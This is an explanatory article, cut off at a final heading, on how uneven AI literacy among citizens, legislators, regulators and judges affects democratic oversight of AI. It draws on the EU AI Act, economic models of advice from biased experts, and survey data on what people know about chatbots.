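# Uneven AI literacy and democratic oversight of AI

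## What AI literacy is and who oversees AI in a democracy

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to use artificial intelligence (AI), understand roughly how it works and judge the claims people make about it. Democratic oversight of AI is the set of powers that let citizens, and the bodies answerable to them, watch, question, restrict and punish those who build or use AI systems. AI literacy varies greatly among people in general and among the voters, legislators, regulators and judges who hold these powers. Educators and campaigners often argue that these differences weaken oversight. Someone who does not understand a system will struggle to notice when it goes wrong and will have to trust somebody who does, quite possibly an employee of the company that sells it.

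The argument is plausible, but people who make it use "literacy" to mean several different abilities, and tend not to separate claims that need different kinds of evidence.

### Definitions of AI literacy

The main academic definition of AI literacy comes from *What is AI Literacy?* by Long and Magerko (2020), two computing researchers at Georgia Tech. They reviewed 150 documents, from university syllabi to opinion polls, and defined AI literacy as "a set of competencies" that lets people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and in their jobs. They listed 17 competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. For example, a literate person can recognise when a product uses AI, and knows that people choose and tune the models and that the training data shapes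 the results. AI literacy requires ordinary computer skills but not programming.

Long and Magerko had users in mind, so their competencies include little about oversight. The closest is the one on ethics, which involves describing different views on issues such as bias, transparency and accountability, but not knowing which office takes complaints. Some of the content is also out of date. In 2020 they wrote that people were still better than AI at most tasks requiring creativity or the transfer of knowledge, and anyone who learned that as a fixed fact would now misjudge many systems.

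Article 3(56) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines AI literacy. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it means the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to "make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. Providers develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Deployers are organisations and professionals who use them, and affected persons are people the systems are used on, such as job applicants ranked by software. The definition does not mention legislators, judges or citizens in general. However, *Recital 20*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, gives "to enable democratic control" as a reason for promoting AI literacy. Lawmakers therefore considered democratic oversight but wrote the definition around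 the sale and use of products.

They also set no level that counts as enough, and the Commission has declined to set one, as interface notes in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It softened the duty of providers and deployers to train their staff but did not change the definition.

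A third definition is much more closely related to oversight. In September 2026, ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI literacy. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026), the Council's summary of the recommendation, divides AI literacy into practical, technological and human dimensions. It gives priority to the human dimension, which covers AI's effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law. People who are AI literate in this sense can question claims about AI, refuse to use it, challenge unlawful decisions and take part in deciding how governments should regulate it.

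### Skill in use, understanding and oversight competence

Dividing AI literacy into three parts helps with questions about oversight. Skill in use is the ability to get good results from AI tools. Understanding is a rough grasp of how the systems work, for instance that a model learns patterns from data and that its outputs are based on probability and may be wrong. Oversight competence is the ability to ask the right questions about an AI system, recognize which answers to doubt, and know which remedies exist.

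A person can be skilled at using AI but have no competence in overseeing it. Suppose the head of a city's benefits office uses a chatbot skilfully every day. A vendor sells her fraud-detection software described as "95% accurate". The office handles 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. If the software judges 95% of the fraudulent claims correctly and 95% of the honest ones, it will flag 95 frauds and 495 honest claimants, so about five in six of the people flagged are honest. Her daily work with a chatbot would not have prompted her to ask how often the software flags honest people or how they can appeal. A colleague who had never used a chatbot but had once audited a drug-testing programme might have asked these questions immediately.

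Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, make a similar point by distinguishing consumers from agents. They count a highly skilled user who treats AI purely as a productivity tool as a consumer. Someone with modest technical skills can be an agent by asking why a system frames a question the way it does and whose knowledge it leaves out. They looked at four AI literacy frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO and the European Commission with the OECD, and found that none goes beyond careful and responsible use. Their argument is philosophical, with the frameworks as illustrations, and they did not measure anyone's skills.

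Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comprehensive AI Literacy*, a position paper on education, that training in how to operate AI tools is crowding out critical reasoning about them, and that people mistake technical proficiency for competence. If they are right, surveys that measure how often people use AI, or how confident they feel about it, will overstate how many people could oversee it.

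### The oversight chain

Four groups oversee AI in a democracy. Citizens vote, file complaints and comment on proposed rules. Legislators write the law and hold hearings. Regulators run tests and inspections and issue fines. Courts interpret the law and judge evidence. Each group needs different knowledge, as a recent rule illustrates. In the Digital Omnibus, EU lawmakers banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

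Citizens need the least technical knowledge. A victim of such an image has to suspect that an AI product made it, know that this may be illegal and know where to complain. The AI Act lets people complain to authorities and get explanations of certain decisions. As AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains, the Act also covers systems that process no personal data, which the EU's data protection law does not. These rights are of little use to people who do not know that AI was involved, and Long and Magerko report that users often do not. Citizens also need to know enough to tell candidates' AI policies apart when they vote.

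Legislators have to decide which systems a ban should cover. Banning every system able to make such images would have included general-purpose image generators whose makers never intended that use, while a ban limited to apps sold for the purpose would have encouraged sellers to market them as something else. The text that Parliament and Council adopted covers systems built for the purpose and also those where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Drafting it required knowing that a model can do things nobody designed it to do, and that safeguards exist, including refusal training (teaching a model to turn down certain requests) and filters on its output. Legislators also need to be able to notice when a witness at a hearing has not answered the question.

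Regulators face the heaviest technical demands. To enforce the ban, an inspector must design attempts to produce the forbidden images, run them often enough to show that the result is reproducible, and decide whether to believe the company's own tests. According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, each member state must give its AI authorities enough permanent staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies", as well as of data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and health and safety risks. The state must review these needs every year. This legal requirement is not evidence that any authority has found such staff.

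Finally, courts will have to interpret the ban, which treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A company's expert might testify that its filter blocks 99% of attempts, and the regulator's expert might reply that she got around it in an afternoon. The judge doesn't need to understand the mathematics of image generation to work out which expert's test is closer to what users actually do.

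International law already includes the idea that everyone needs some knowledge and a few people need much more. Holmes, in *Discussion paper on Draft Recommendation on AI literacy*, quotes Article 20 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the EU ratified in May 2026. The article commits states to promote adequate digital literacy throughout the population and "specific expert skills" among those who assess and prevent AI risks.

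Because the groups depend on one another, ignorance in one limits what better-informed groups can achieve. Even an expert inspector can punish only what legislators have prohibited, and a court hears only the cases that somebody brings. But one well-informed complaint can prompt all the other groups to act.

### What can go wrong when overseers know less

One of the main dangers is what economists and political scientists call information asymmetry, in which one party, here usually the AI company, knows much more than the party overseeing it. The company has seen the training data and the results of its internal tests. AI literacy closes only part of this gap, since even an expert cannot read test results that a company keeps to itself. The law sometimes adds to the company's advantage. Under the AI Act's definitions, whether a system's "intended purpose" is illegal depends on what the provider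 has specified in its own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

Delegation means handing a decision to someone who knows more but may want something different, so whoever delegates gains knowledge but gives up some control. Legislators delegate to regulators, who may in turn rely on private bodies to test and certify products.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, since officials who learn most of what they know about AI from the companies may come to see problems as the companies do.

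Technocracy, or rule by experts instead of citizens or elected representatives, is a different worry, because the experts may be honest, independent and right about the technology. But they have no special authority on questions of value. An engineer can calculate that fraud software will catch 95 frauds and wrongly flag 495 honest people. The public and its representatives should decide whether that is acceptable, and they can hardly do so if they never learn the figures.

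### Low literacy and unequal literacy

Low average AI literacy and unequal AI literacy can cause different harms. For example, two parliaments of 100 members could both average 4 on the same ten-point test. In the first, every member scores 4, and nobody can tell when a witness is bluffing. In the second, twenty members score 8 and can tell, while the other eighty score 3 and have to decide whether to trust those twenty.

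When average AI literacy is low, the likely harm is that errors go uncorrected. Long and Magerko warn that widespread misconceptions about AI can lead to "misdirected regulatory action". They also report that many people equate AI with robots. Voters who do so might press for rules on robots while overlooking the software that sorts their benefit claims. But Long and Magerko mention misdirected regulation only in passing, in their introduction, and did not set out to test the claim.

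Unequal knowledge shifts power towards those who have it. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, argue that gaps in public knowledge create an opportunity for people who understand how powerful a good story about AI can be and have the money to spread it. Lund and Teel give further reasons to expect the inequality to grow: the best models cost money, educated users are better at questioning the output, and AI helps people who are already capable the most. In the EU, at least a fifth of firms use AI while nearly half the population lacks basic digital skills, according to the European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury*. Much of the divide therefore begins with basic digital skills, before AI is involved.

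The divided parliament may govern AI better than the uniform one, because it at least contains people who can catch a mistake. Whether it does depends on what those twenty members want and whether the other eighty can check them. The distinction also matters for remedies. A course that lifts everybody by one point leaves the divide unchanged, and one that mostly attracts people who already know a lot will raise the average and widen the divide.

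### The claim in three steps

The claim that uneven AI literacy weakens democratic oversight holds only if a gap in AI literacy exists, the gap changes what overseers do, and those changes make oversight worse.

To show that a gap exists, researchers need to test the knowledge of comparable samples of citizens, legislators, officials and judges. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for such tests, and frequency of AI use is a worse one. The tests should cover evidence and remedies as well as how machine learning works, or they won't measure oversight competence at all.

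To show that the gap changes behaviour, researchers need to compare overseers who differ in AI literacy but are otherwise alike. The cleanest method is to train a randomly chosen half of a group and see whether they then vote, question, complain or rule differently from the rest. Without an experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of knowledge from that of education, income or interest, since a legislator who knows a lot about AI probably cared about it beforehand. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia cite a study in which a media literacy programme strengthened adolescents' intention to take part in civic life, and they suppose that AI courses would have a similar effect. This is weak support, because the programme taught media literacy rather than AI literacy and the reported effect was on intentions rather than behaviour.

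The last step is the hardest to establish, because it needs a measure of good oversight that does not assume informed overseers do better. Possible measures include the share of harmful systems that regulators catch, the number of false alarms, how long regulators take to act, and how well the rules match what citizens want once they have studied the issue. Changed behaviour could be harmless or even useful. For example, a legislator who knows she lacks expertise may insist on an independent test where a more confident colleague would accept the company's figures.

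Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia present two British cases as examples of what better AI literacy can lead to. The Home Office dropped an algorithm that its critics considered discriminatory, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the government abandoned an algorithm for grading A-levels, the exams that end secondary school. Public pressure plainly worked, but it is much less clear that AI literacy caused that pressure. A pupil whose grade was lower than her teachers had predicted had reason to object even if she didn't know how the algorithm worked.

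## When an overseer who knows less can still control an expert

Legislators who hand decisions to officials usually know less than the officials do. Political scientists disagree about whether legislators can still keep control, as Lupia and McCubbins (1994) explain in *Learning from Oversight*. Some expect officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to giving up control. Others think the usual tools of oversight are enough to prevent this. The same disagreement arises when regulators depend on AI companies, and economists have built models that show when each side is right. These models show how much an overseer has to know and what can make up for knowing less, though they are not evidence about AI.

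### Advice from a biased expert

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* by Crawford and Sobel (1982). In its simplest version, an overseer has to choose a policy, a number from 0 to 1. Only the expert knows the right number, and the overseer considers every value equally likely. The expert wants the policy to be higher than the right number by a fixed amount, his bias b. The overseer's loss is the square of her error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. Economists call the expert's advice cheap talk because he can say anything without penalty and she cannot check it.

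Suppose a regulator must decide how much a self-driving system may do without human supervision, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The right answer depends on how safe the system is, which only the company's chief engineer knows. Like the regulator, he wants tight limits on a dangerous system, but he always wants the system to have 0.1 more freedom than she would allow if she knew what he knows.

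The expert cannot simply tell the overseer the number. If she believed him, he would add 0.1 to it, and if she corrected for that, he would add more. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the professor gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention. The adviser says that the conflict is very serious, rather than saying that he likes intervening.

Vague advice can still be honest. With a bias of 0.1, the engineer can credibly say only whether the right number is below or above 0.3. If he says "below", the regulator chooses the middle of that range, 0.15, and if he says "above", she chooses 0.65. When the right number is 0.25, he would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below". When it is 0.35, he would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he truthfully says "above". A dividing line at 0.5 would not work, because the regulator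 would then choose 0.25 or 0.75, and an engineer who knew the right number was 0.45 would want 0.55 and falsely say "above".

More detailed advice is impossible at this bias. The engineer stays honest only if each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Two ranges fit, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7, but three would need more than 1.2 in total. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges do not fit, so his advice is worthless.

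An overseer who knows only that the answer lies in a range of width w, and picks the middle, has an expected loss of w²/12. With no advice, w is 1 and the loss is 0.083. With the engineer's advice, the loss falls to about 0.031. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figure for this case. Most of the remaining loss comes when the engineer says "above", because that leaves a range of 0.7. The regulator learns much more when he admits that the system needs tight limits than when he reassures her.

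### How much the overseer needs to know

The regulator could also let the engineer decide. He would always set the policy 0.1 too high, which gives her a loss of b², or 0.01. That is about a third of her loss when she listens to him and decides herself. She does better because his decision, though biased, uses everything he knows, and she would have only the little he can credibly tell her.

Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that, well beyond this example, an overseer does better to delegate than to listen, provided the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Changing how the two communicate helps little. Blume and colleagues found that a small chance that a message goes astray can make the expert's advice more informative, but in their example with a bias of 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

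Suppose the regulator has studied self-driving systems and can place the right answer within a range of width w without help. Her expected loss from deciding alone is w²/12, which is less than 0.01 when w is below about 0.35, so she should then keep the decision. The engineer's advice doesn't change this, because he cannot credibly tell her anything more when the range is narrower than 0.4.

The threshold is about three and a half times the expert's bias, so it changes with the expert:

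| Expert's bias | Loss if she listens | Loss if he decides | She should decide alone if her range is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | any range |

How much AI literacy an overseer needs therefore depends on how biased the adviser is. If he is nearly neutral, the regulator would need precise knowledge to decide better than he does, but she loses little by trusting him. She needs only rough knowledge to decide better than a badly biased adviser, and at a bias of 0.3 she should make the decision herself even if she knows nothing.

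A modest amount of training might also leave the policy unchanged. A regulator who narrows her range from 0.9 to 0.5 makes much better decisions alone, reducing her loss from 0.068 to 0.021. But if the engineer's bias is 0.1, she should still delegate, and the engineer will choose the same policy as before.

She can make better use of rough knowledge by setting limits. If she knows that the right answer lies between 0.2 and 0.7, she can let the engineer choose any number up to 0.6. This rules out his most excessive choices and cuts the loss from 0.010 to about 0.007. But she has to set the limit in advance. Dessein found that an overseer who delegates but keeps a right of veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is because an expert who expects a veto tailors his proposals to avoid it.

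### What the model leaves out

The overseer in the model knows exactly how biased the expert is, but legislators often don't. If the regulator thinks the engineer's bias is 0.1 when it is 0.3, she will delegate and lose 0.09, which is slightly worse than deciding in complete ignorance. Knowing who pays an expert and what he stands to gain can therefore matter as much as knowing how the technology works. This knowledge is part of oversight competence, though a course on machine learning might not cover it.

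The expert in the model also knows the answer from the start, whereas real experts choose what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who can look into what serves his own interests or what serves the overseer's. If he has the final say, he learns what serves his own. But if he must persuade the overseer, she will discount advice based on self-serving research, so he has a reason to learn things that are useful to them both. When he does, keeping control is better than delegating. This suggests that a regulator who keeps the decision might get AI companies to run safety tests they would not otherwise run.

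Many oversight decisions are yes or no, such as whether a product may go on sale. Sørensen, in *Accept or Reject*, finds that in such cases an uninformed overseer gets the same outcome from listening to the expert's recommendation as from letting the expert decide. The expert recommends some bad projects along with enough good ones to make accepting worthwhile on average, and the more biased the expert is, the more bad projects get through. A regulator whose only information is the company's recommendation therefore gains little from having the authority to refuse.

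*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. For some degrees of disagreement, this works better than letting the junior official decide, because the way the senior official filters the information makes the junior one more willing to be honest.

Finally, the model counts only errors. The engineer's extra 0.1 might reflect his company's profits or a sincere view about how much risk is worth taking for safer or cheaper transport, which is a question of value. An overseer who always delegated to the better-informed party would create something like what the political theorist Robert Dahl called guardianship, government by those who know best.

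### Reasons to believe an expert

An overseer who cannot judge a claim may still be able to judge the person making it. Lupia and McCubbins worked out when this is possible in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), and Lupia (2004) presents the book's models and experiments in slides. In their model, a listener must choose between two options, and a speaker tells her which is better for her. She is unsure whether he knows the answer and whether he shares her interests. A speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if their interests agree and lies if they conflict. She should believe him only if she thinks that he might know something she doesn't and that their interests are more likely than not to agree.

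If an expert knows the answer and there is a 60% chance that he shares a listener's interests, a listener with no prior opinion will be right 60% of the time by following his advice. The advice is less useful to someone with a strong opinion. If she is already 80% sure that a bill is good and he tells her it is bad, she should still be about 73% sure that it is good.

Lupia counts a voter as competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information, so people can be competent while knowing very few details. He compared groups of voters in a California exit poll on five rival insurance measures. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew who had endorsed them could vote much as well-informed voters did. This was not an experiment, so the voters who knew the endorsements may have differed from the rest in other ways.

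These shortcuts go wrong when people misjudge the speaker. In a telephone survey of 1,464 people, interviewers told randomly chosen groups that one of two talk show hosts, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons. Lupia concluded that the host's opinion mattered to people who thought that he was knowledgeable and that he usually agreed with them. But a persuasive speaker can be wrong. A legislator who trusts a friendly AI executive, wrongly believing that they want the same things, will be worse off than one who ignores him.

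Lupia and McCubbins also identified outside conditions that can make up for a lack of trust. One is verification, a chance that the truth will come out before the listener decides. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the speaker shares the listener's interests and a 70% chance that his interests oppose hers. If there is also a 40% chance that someone will correct him when he lies, what she hears will be right 58% of the time, and she can reasonably act on it.

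Costly effort is a weaker signal. If a company spends €2 million fighting a rule, it presumably expects the rule to cost it at least that much. A legislator learns that the company has a lot at stake, but not whether the rule is good.

A penalty deters lying when the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If a company gains 10 by hiding a fault and the fine is 200, hiding it is profitable on average only if the chance of having to pay the fine is below 5%. The regulator therefore does not have to understand every system, or even most of them. But the chance of paying depends on the courts as well as the inspectors. If inspectors find 20% of hidden faults and the courts uphold a fifth of the fines, the company pays in only 4% of cases, so hiding the fault is still profitable. If the fine were only 15, the chance of paying would have to be about 67% to deter the company.

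The possibility of a check can discourage lying even when there is no fine. Rasmusen (1993) modelled a politician who can verify what a lobbyist tells him before deciding. A lobbyist whose lie is discovered has wasted his effort, so he has a reason to tell the truth. But checking is expensive. If lobbyists were always truthful, politicians would save money by not checking, and lobbyists could again gain by lying. This is an argument for scheduled or random audits, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

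Lupia and McCubbins tested their model in the laboratory. Subjects earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, and an adviser told them "heads" or "tails". Hidden rolls of a die determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he gained when the subject was right. In some rounds, the experimenters added verification, penalties for lying or a cost of speaking. Lupia reports that in a range of these settings, people chose competently despite lacking details.

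However, the experimenter can look up the result of a coin toss. Some of AI companies' claims, such as forecasts of how a future model will behave, have no result to check when the overseer must decide. Others concern test results that only the company holds. If nobody can show that a statement was false, the chance of detection is zero, and no fine is large enough to deter lying.

### When rival experts can inform a naive judge

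An overseer may be able to rely on opponents to produce evidence where it exists. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier models of communication into those where the expert can say anything, including Crawford and Sobel's, and those where he can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

If the expert cannot fake evidence, a well-informed sceptic can manage without a rival expert. Suppose the vendor of the benefits office's fraud-detection software reports its accuracy but not how many honest people it flags. A sceptical judge assumes that the missing figure is terrible. Vendors with good figures will therefore publish them, and so will vendors with mediocre figures, to avoid being taken for the worst. Eventually only the worst vendors have a reason to say nothing. This works only if the judge knows that the missing figure exists.

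In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined when competition between experts can replace this kind of knowledge. They found that a decision-maker who is well informed and understands the experts' motives may not need competition. If she is poorly informed and doesn't understand their motives, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the fraud-detection case, the company would show the judge that its software is 95% accurate, and a lawyer for the claimants would show her that five in six of the people it flags are honest. She would hear both figures even if she took all evidence at face value and would never have asked for either.

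The condition that Milgrom and Roberts identified, as summarised by the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, is that at least one of the parties must want the truth known, whatever it is. Gentzkow and Kamenica also note that much of the law, including protection of the press and courts in which two sides argue opposing cases, rests on the belief that competition produces information.

Some experimental evidence supports this belief. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins had experts compete to influence people acting as jurors. The experts told the truth often enough for the jurors to make better decisions, although game theory predicted that competition would not produce useful advice. The jurors' decisions improved further when the experts also faced penalties for lying or the threat of verification.

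A legislator can't rely on rivals to expose each other's errors on a subject where they want the same thing. Two AI companies competing for customers will each tell her about flaws in the other's product. But if both products share a flaw, neither company gains by mentioning it, and she might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The same applies if both would lose from stricter liability rules. She needs a witness who gains from exposing the problem, such as a representative of the people it harms, and that witness needs access to the evidence.

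### Complaints in place of inspections

An overseer can also let other people find the problems. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by routinely examining what government agencies do. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to learn what agencies are doing and to complain, and it responds to their complaints.

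Congress tends to prefer fire alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) gives a political reason: routine monitoring takes time and wins few votes, while responding to an alarm makes headlines. Alarms also reduce how much the overseer has to know. A legislator who answers complaints starts with a particular decision and a person who can explain how it affected him, so she doesn't have to work out which of thousands of decisions might be wrong, as she would if she inspected agencies on her own initiative.

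Alarms can also make deterrence much stronger. If a regulator is responsible for 1,000 AI systems and can inspect 20 a year, her chance of catching any given fault in a year is only 2%, even if her inspectors never miss one. A company that gains 10 by leaving a fault in place and risks a fine of 200 then faces an expected fine of only 4, which is too low to deter it. If 30% of faults lead somebody to complain, and the regulator acts correctly on half of those complaints, complaints alone raise the chance to 15% and the expected fine to 30, so the company should now fix the fault.

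This depends on somebody acting on the complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that researchers have studied the procedures for controlling agencies much more than individual legislators' decisions to intervene, even though the procedures sometimes work only if legislators intervene. Each legislator may prefer to leave the work to a colleague.

Such oversight also depends on people who watch and complain. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that fewer watchdog groups and journalists follow them. Oversight that relies on complaints may therefore work at the federal level but fail at the state level, even if the law gives people the same right to complain. Uneven AI literacy could cause a similar problem. People who recognise that software made a decision, and know where to object, will send most of the complaints, so a regulator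 who relies on complaints may miss what is happening to everybody else.

Some people harmed by an algorithm have no way to tell. The British pupils who protested against the A-level algorithm could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, but a job applicant whom ranking software unfairly puts in 200th place sees only an ordinary rejection. The unfairness might become visible only if someone compared the results of several hundred applicants, which only the employer and the software company have. More AI literacy would help some applicants to ask whether the employer used software, but they still could not make the comparison. Regulators therefore have to look for harms like this without waiting for complaints, and they need inspectors who know what to look for.

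## What citizens know about AI and whose opinions reach government

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI and about half use chatbots, but only about a quarter can pick out the correct description of how a chatbot produces an answer. This knowledge varies with education and, less regularly, with age. People also differ in how often they tell pollsters and officials what they think. Governments may therefore hear mostly from people who know more about AI, or from people with more money and status, and these people don't always want the same rules as everyone else.

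### Awareness, use and tested knowledge

Many figures on public knowledge of AI are self-reported. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, described in Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 48% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% had heard a little. Only 18% were extremely or very confident that they could use a chatbot, and 51% did not use one. When asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Fewer people may therefore equate AI with robots now than Long and Magerko reported in 2020. In Pew's full report, *Americans and AI* (2026), about four in ten adults said they used chatbots to search for information, and 13% said they got news from them.

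None of these questions has a right answer. In August 2025, two American organisations, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, asked 2,301 US adults several that do. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the data they published:

| Question | Chose the right answer | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | 86% | They play video games (5%) or control robots (5%) |
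| How does AI learn to write? | 39% | Programmers wrote down rules for it (33%) |
| What does a chatbot do when it answers? | 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What does it mean for AI to "hallucinate"? | 51% | It creates images in its mind (21%) |

People could choose among four descriptions of what a chatbot does when it answers, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The 28% who answered correctly are within the survey's margin of error of that figure. But people were not guessing at random, because 45% chose the database and only 6% chose a human writing in the background. Many Americans seem to have a definite and mistaken theory of how chatbots work. Mishra suspects that this theory leads people to trust the answers too much, which is plausible, although the questions he analysed did not measure trust.

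Using chatbots did little to correct the mistake. Among regular users, 27% knew how a chatbot forms an answer, while 44% thought the answer came from a database. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that AI can make things up (49% against 52%), though the gap is too small to mean much. Frequent users knew more about how AI learns to write. Practice may therefore bring some understanding, but many users still lacked the knowledge that would make them doubt an answer.

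The questions are an imperfect test. Many chatbots now search the web before replying, so the belief that they look things up is less wrong than it was in 2022. Mishra also describes no question about where to complain or how to appeal, and a person could answer everything correctly and still have no oversight competence.

SAIL4ALL, a longer test that Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues published in 2025 for the general adult population, contains 56 statements about AI under four themes. Respondents mark each statement true or false, whereas many other scales ask people to rate themselves, according to *Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (2026). The true-or-false format prevents overconfidence from inflating scores, but guessing still can, since someone who guessed every answer would get about 28 right.

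*Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026), a paper on AI literacy in universities, cites a review of 16 AI literacy scales. Most were internally consistent, but researchers had checked few of them for measurement error or for whether they work equally well in different cultures. A difference between two countries' scores could therefore come from the wording of the questions.

### Education, income and age

A Dutch survey from June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, gives the most detailed picture of how knowledge differs within a population. Wang, Boerman and colleagues (2024), in *The artificial intelligence divide*, asked 1,088 people whether four statements about AI in online news and entertainment were true, for example that websites show everyone the same content. They discouraged guessing and let people answer "I do not know". They also asked people to rate their own skills, such as finding the settings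 that turn personalisation off, and to say how much they liked content that AI had tailored to them. A statistical method that looks for clusters of similar answers then sorted the respondents into five groups:

| Group | Share of sample | Answers right, out of 4 | Self-rated skill, 1 to 5 | Average age | Low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 44% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 49 | 16% |
| Expert advocates | 25% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 42 | 9% |
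| Expert sceptics | 15% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 56 | 22% |
| Unskilled sceptics | 9% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 62 | 42% |
| Neutral unskilled | 7% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 58 | 42% |

The two least skilled groups were older and much less educated than the average users. Wang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and skill at protecting privacy, and people with low education still had 3.4 times the odds of highly educated people of being unskilled sceptics rather than average users. A second survey five months later, with a different sample, produced the same two groups and the expert sceptics.

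The name "expert sceptics" is misleading, because this group's knowledge and skills did not differ significantly from those of average users. They differed in their strong dislike of personalised content. The contrast between the groups also depends heavily on people's ratings of their own skills. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with test scores, so they account for about 12% of the variation in knowledge.

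Wang and colleagues did not look at income. A different Wang, Sai Wang of Hong Kong Baptist University, did, using Pew data on 10,087 US adults. According to the Taylor & Francis press release *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*, she and her colleagues found that people with more education or income were better at recognising where AI is used, felt more familiar with it and used it more. Education predicted use more strongly than income did. Recognising AI was also more closely associated with feeling well informed about it than with using it, perhaps because people use recommendation systems on streaming services every day without realising that they are AI.

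Differences in how well people recognise AI matter most to overseers who rely on complaints, but they can also disadvantage people directly. Sai Wang points out that job applicants who know an employer screens applications with AI can adapt their CVs, while those who don't may miss opportunities.

The relationship between knowledge and age is less clear. Search Engine Journal reports that Pew found 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, found that those under 55 were also more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge of AI.

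But Bryson Gillette, a polling and communications firm, tested people by listing 16 things and asking which ones AI could already do. Nearly half of the top scorers (47%) were 55 or older, and 36% of the lowest scorers were under 35. The youngest adults, however, did best on the Searchlight and Tavern question about how AI learns to write. Older people may know less about how the technology works but more about what the news has reported it doing.

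Education has a steadier effect. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 53% of top scorers had been to college, while 78% of the lowest scorers had not. Graduates also did better on the Searchlight and Tavern questions about how AI learns and what a hallucination is.

### Who has no opinion on AI governance

Some people who know little about AI do not tell the government what they want, and they differ from those who do. Binst, Bircan and Smets (2025), in *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance*, studied who answers "don't know" in the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The 2019 survey included four questions about AI governance, put to 27,382 people. 7% had no opinion on whether companies should tell people when a service uses AI, and 12% had none on the more abstract question of how to make sure that developers build AI ethically.

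Binst and colleagues then estimated who was most likely to give no opinion on the ethics question. The chance was 1.6% for a male professional aged 25 to 34 with a long education and no trouble paying his bills, and 6.9% for a farmer or fisherman who was otherwise like him. Women, older people and those who had left education early also answered "don't know" more often. A second Eurobarometer, from 2021, showed a similar inequality on two other questions about AI.

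Binst and colleagues explain the pattern with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people of high status grow up expecting others to listen to them, so they form opinions and feel entitled to state them, while people of low status learn that politics is for somebody else. Consistent with this, respondents who felt that their voice counted in their country or in the EU were more likely to answer. When the researchers took account of this feeling, internet use and perceived social class, the gap between the farmer and the professional shrank from about 5 percentage points to 2.

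The researchers did not test anyone's knowledge of AI, so they could not separate ignorance of AI from a general reluctance to speak. The difference matters for training because a course in machine learning might give a farmer the vocabulary to answer the question but would not persuade him that anyone in Brussels will read his answer.

"Don't know" can also be a sensible reply. Some people who answer are guessing, and a person who admits to having no view on how companies should develop AI ethically may be giving the pollster better information than they are. Problems arise when analysts discard such people altogether. Binst and colleagues cite one study of attitudes to AI whose sample fell from 27,901 to 16,672 after the researchers removed missing answers. Those who remained were probably better educated than the public whose opinions the study was meant to describe.

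### Who answers consultations on AI

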